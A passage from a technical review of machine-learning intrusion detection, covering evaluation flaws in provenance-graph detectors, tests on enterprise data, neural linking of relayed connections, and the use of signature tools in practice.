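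The difference came from giving credit for near misses. ThreaTrace's scoring counts labelled nodes as detected if an alarm is within two links of them, and ignores false alarms within two links of a labelled node. This turned seven correct alarms into 12,847 detections and left 843 false alarms. Closeness to an attack is weak evidence that an alarm would help an analyst, because when Moon and colleagues examined another detector's false alarms, they found that comparable harmless nodes were often close to labelled nodes too.

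Another problem was that the code for Orthrus and Velox saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the test data. Moon and colleagues measured the effect with attack detection precision (ADP), a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for finding at least one node from each attack with few false alarms. They trained each model 40 times on each dataset and compared the version that did best on the test data with the last version saved.

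| Dataset | Detector | ADP, version chosen on test data | ADP, last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | Orthrus | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Cadets | Velox | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Theia | Orthrus | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Theia | Velox | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The scores fell by up to half, but the detectors' ranking on each dataset stayed the same. The complex detector scored higher on Cadets and the simpler one on Theia, so neither design was better overall.

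The audit also qualifies Bilot and colleagues' conclusion that detection "does not require modeling graph patterns". Velox was supposed to use only each node's own attributes, but a programming error gave it some information about the graph. When a node was the source of some events in a batch and the target of *d* others, the code multiplied its features by 1 + 1/*d*. Correcting the error lowered Velox's score on Cadets, but the effect on Theia was unclear. Even so, a corrected version that represented file paths differently reached an ADP of 1.00 on Cadets. A simple neural network can therefore compete with complex ones, although the original experiment didn't establish that it could do so without information about the graph.

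### Provenance detectors on company computers

DARPA's recordings are several years old, and the user activity in them was simple. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five learned detectors, at their published settings, on data from two commercial security services, one with about 5,000 Windows users and the other with about 10,000 Linux users.

When the researchers trained the detectors on data from a clean Windows test machine and then attacked that machine, the average AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.60 when the training data came from a real user's Windows computer, and to 0.49, no better than guessing, when they came from a Linux machine. Surprisingly, in tests on the Linux machine, training on Windows data instead of Linux data raised the average AUC from 0.51 to 0.64, perhaps because the Windows data were more varied.

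The researchers then tested the detectors on two real attacks. In one, intruders broke into more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. On one of these machines, four of the five detectors had an AUC below 0.65. Orthrus, which raises very few alerts, flagged nine of 31,729 malicious nodes. The fifth detector, Nodlink, detected 86% of the malicious processes, with an AUC of 0.92. It relies heavily on the wording of commands, and the attackers had encoded theirs in a format that was rare on that machine. A simple rule that flags encoded commands might have worked just as well, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test one.

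Nodlink also raised almost 40,000 false alarms from one day's logs, too many for an analyst to read one by one. But the same few programs had run repeatedly, so the false alarms concerned only 321 distinct items, and the correct alarms concerned 112. Grouping the alarms would therefore leave a few hundred items to check, though this is for only one machine.

On another computer, where new programs and addresses appeared every day, three of the detectors had false alarm rates above 23% even when there was no attack. Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false alarm rate from about 25% to 10% by grouping similar processes and treating the common groups as harmless.

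These results can't show whether rules would have done better. Xiao and colleagues chose their real attacks from alerts raised by a rule-based system, so the rules had already found at least part of each one. The test therefore excluded any real attack that the rules missed entirely.

The fastest neural network took 4.3 seconds to score a graph of more than 600,000 nodes and links on an A100, an expensive graphics processor. Some of the others were slower by orders of magnitude. These times exclude building the graph.

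### Linking relayed connections

Neural networks get their strongest results on raw sequences and timing. Two examples from earlier sections are the Elman network, which used its memory of past events, and A-THENA, which read packets and their arrival times directly. The most demanding test is detecting intruders who hide their location by passing their traffic through a chain of other people's machines.

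Each connection in such a chain may look normal and its contents may be encrypted, but the same bursts of data pass through all of them. If bursts enter a machine at 0, 2.3 and 2.9 seconds and similar bursts leave it at 0.1, 2.4 and 3.0 seconds, the two connections probably belong to the same chain. Their flow records show only totals and averages, which thousands of unrelated connections might share.

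*Tracing the Chain* tests a neural network called ESPRESSO on this task. It divides 36 seconds of traffic into intervals of 30 milliseconds and records nine quantities for each, such as the packets and bytes sent in each direction. A transformer then converts the connection into lists of numbers. Training uses three connections at a time: one connection *a*, its partner *p* from the same chain, and an unrelated connection *n*. The error to minimise is:

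max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two connections' lists of numbers and m is a chosen margin. If the partner is at distance 0.4, the unrelated connection at 0.5 and the margin is 0.2, the error is 0.1. Training then moves the partner closer and the unrelated connection further away until their distances differ by at least 0.2.

The detector has to compare so many pairs of connections that even a low false alarm rate would overwhelm analysts. In the paper's example, a monitor compares a million pairs an hour, ten of which are real relays. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms an hour, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten. The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, in a test that linked traffic inside an organisation's computer network with traffic crossing its border.

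| How the machines relay the traffic | DeepCoFFEA | DeepCoFFEA, modified | ESPRESSO | ESPRESSO with extra training on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted remote login (SSH) | 2.0% | 48.4% | 71.0% | 94.6% |
| Plain TCP connection | 34.6% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden in network control messages (ICMP) | 10.4% | 60.0% | 71.4% | 73.1% |
| Hidden in website address lookups (DNS) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
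| A random mixture | 3.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 41.3% |

The experiment doesn't measure how much a neural network adds over simpler methods. DeepCoFFEA and its modified version are also neural networks, and the researchers didn't test older statistical methods, such as comparing the gaps between packets, because earlier studies had found them weaker. Finding 95% of SSH relays with so few false alarms is still impressive, and a detector limited to ordinary flow records would lack the evidence to do it.

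The modified DeepCoFFEA has no transformer, but it receives the whole 36 seconds in the same 30-millisecond intervals as ESPRESSO. This change in input alone accounts for most of the improvement on SSH and nearly all of it on plain TCP connections. Much of the gain therefore came from presenting the data so that the two connections line up in time, which might also help a simpler method.

All the traffic was simulated, and every unrelated connection came from another simulated relay. The data included no ordinary web browsing, file transfers or database queries, so the false alarm rate could be much higher on a real computer network. Administrators also relay connections for legitimate reasons, so a correct match doesn't prove an attack. The researchers suggest using the length of the chain as another clue, because legitimate chains are usually short. A separate neural network correctly estimated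 the number of machines in 92% of SSH chains.

Attackers could also exploit the sensitivity to jitter described earlier. When the researchers doubled the number of packets in SSH traffic by adding dummy ones, ESPRESSO's detection rate fell from 71% to 50%. When they also delayed three-quarters of the packets by up to a second, it fell to 0.4%.

### What organisations use

In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Feng and Sakurai (2025) judge that "feature-based detection", by which they seem to mean signatures, remains the mainstream in network monitoring, and that neural networks are used very little in practice. Snort, a signature-based detector first released in 1998, is now part of Cisco's commercial firewalls. Suricata, a similar program, and the network monitor Zeek are at the core of several other security products.

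Feng and Sakurai attribute the limited use of neural networks mainly to their unreliable performance outside the laboratory. They also cite the shortage of labelled attacks and the difficulty of explaining alarms, both of which Cannady raised in 1998. Their survey describes products and research but doesn't count how many organisations use each method, so their judgement is informed but imprecise.

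Evidence from 2026 is broadly consistent with that judgement but doesn't settle it. SANS found AI tools in most security operations centres but a defined role for them in far fewer, and most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed rejected language models for detecting attacks. Neither study counts the organisations that rely on a neural network to detect intrusions. A simple count could also mislead, because commercial products may contain neural networks that their users don't know about, and many combine signatures with learned detectors.
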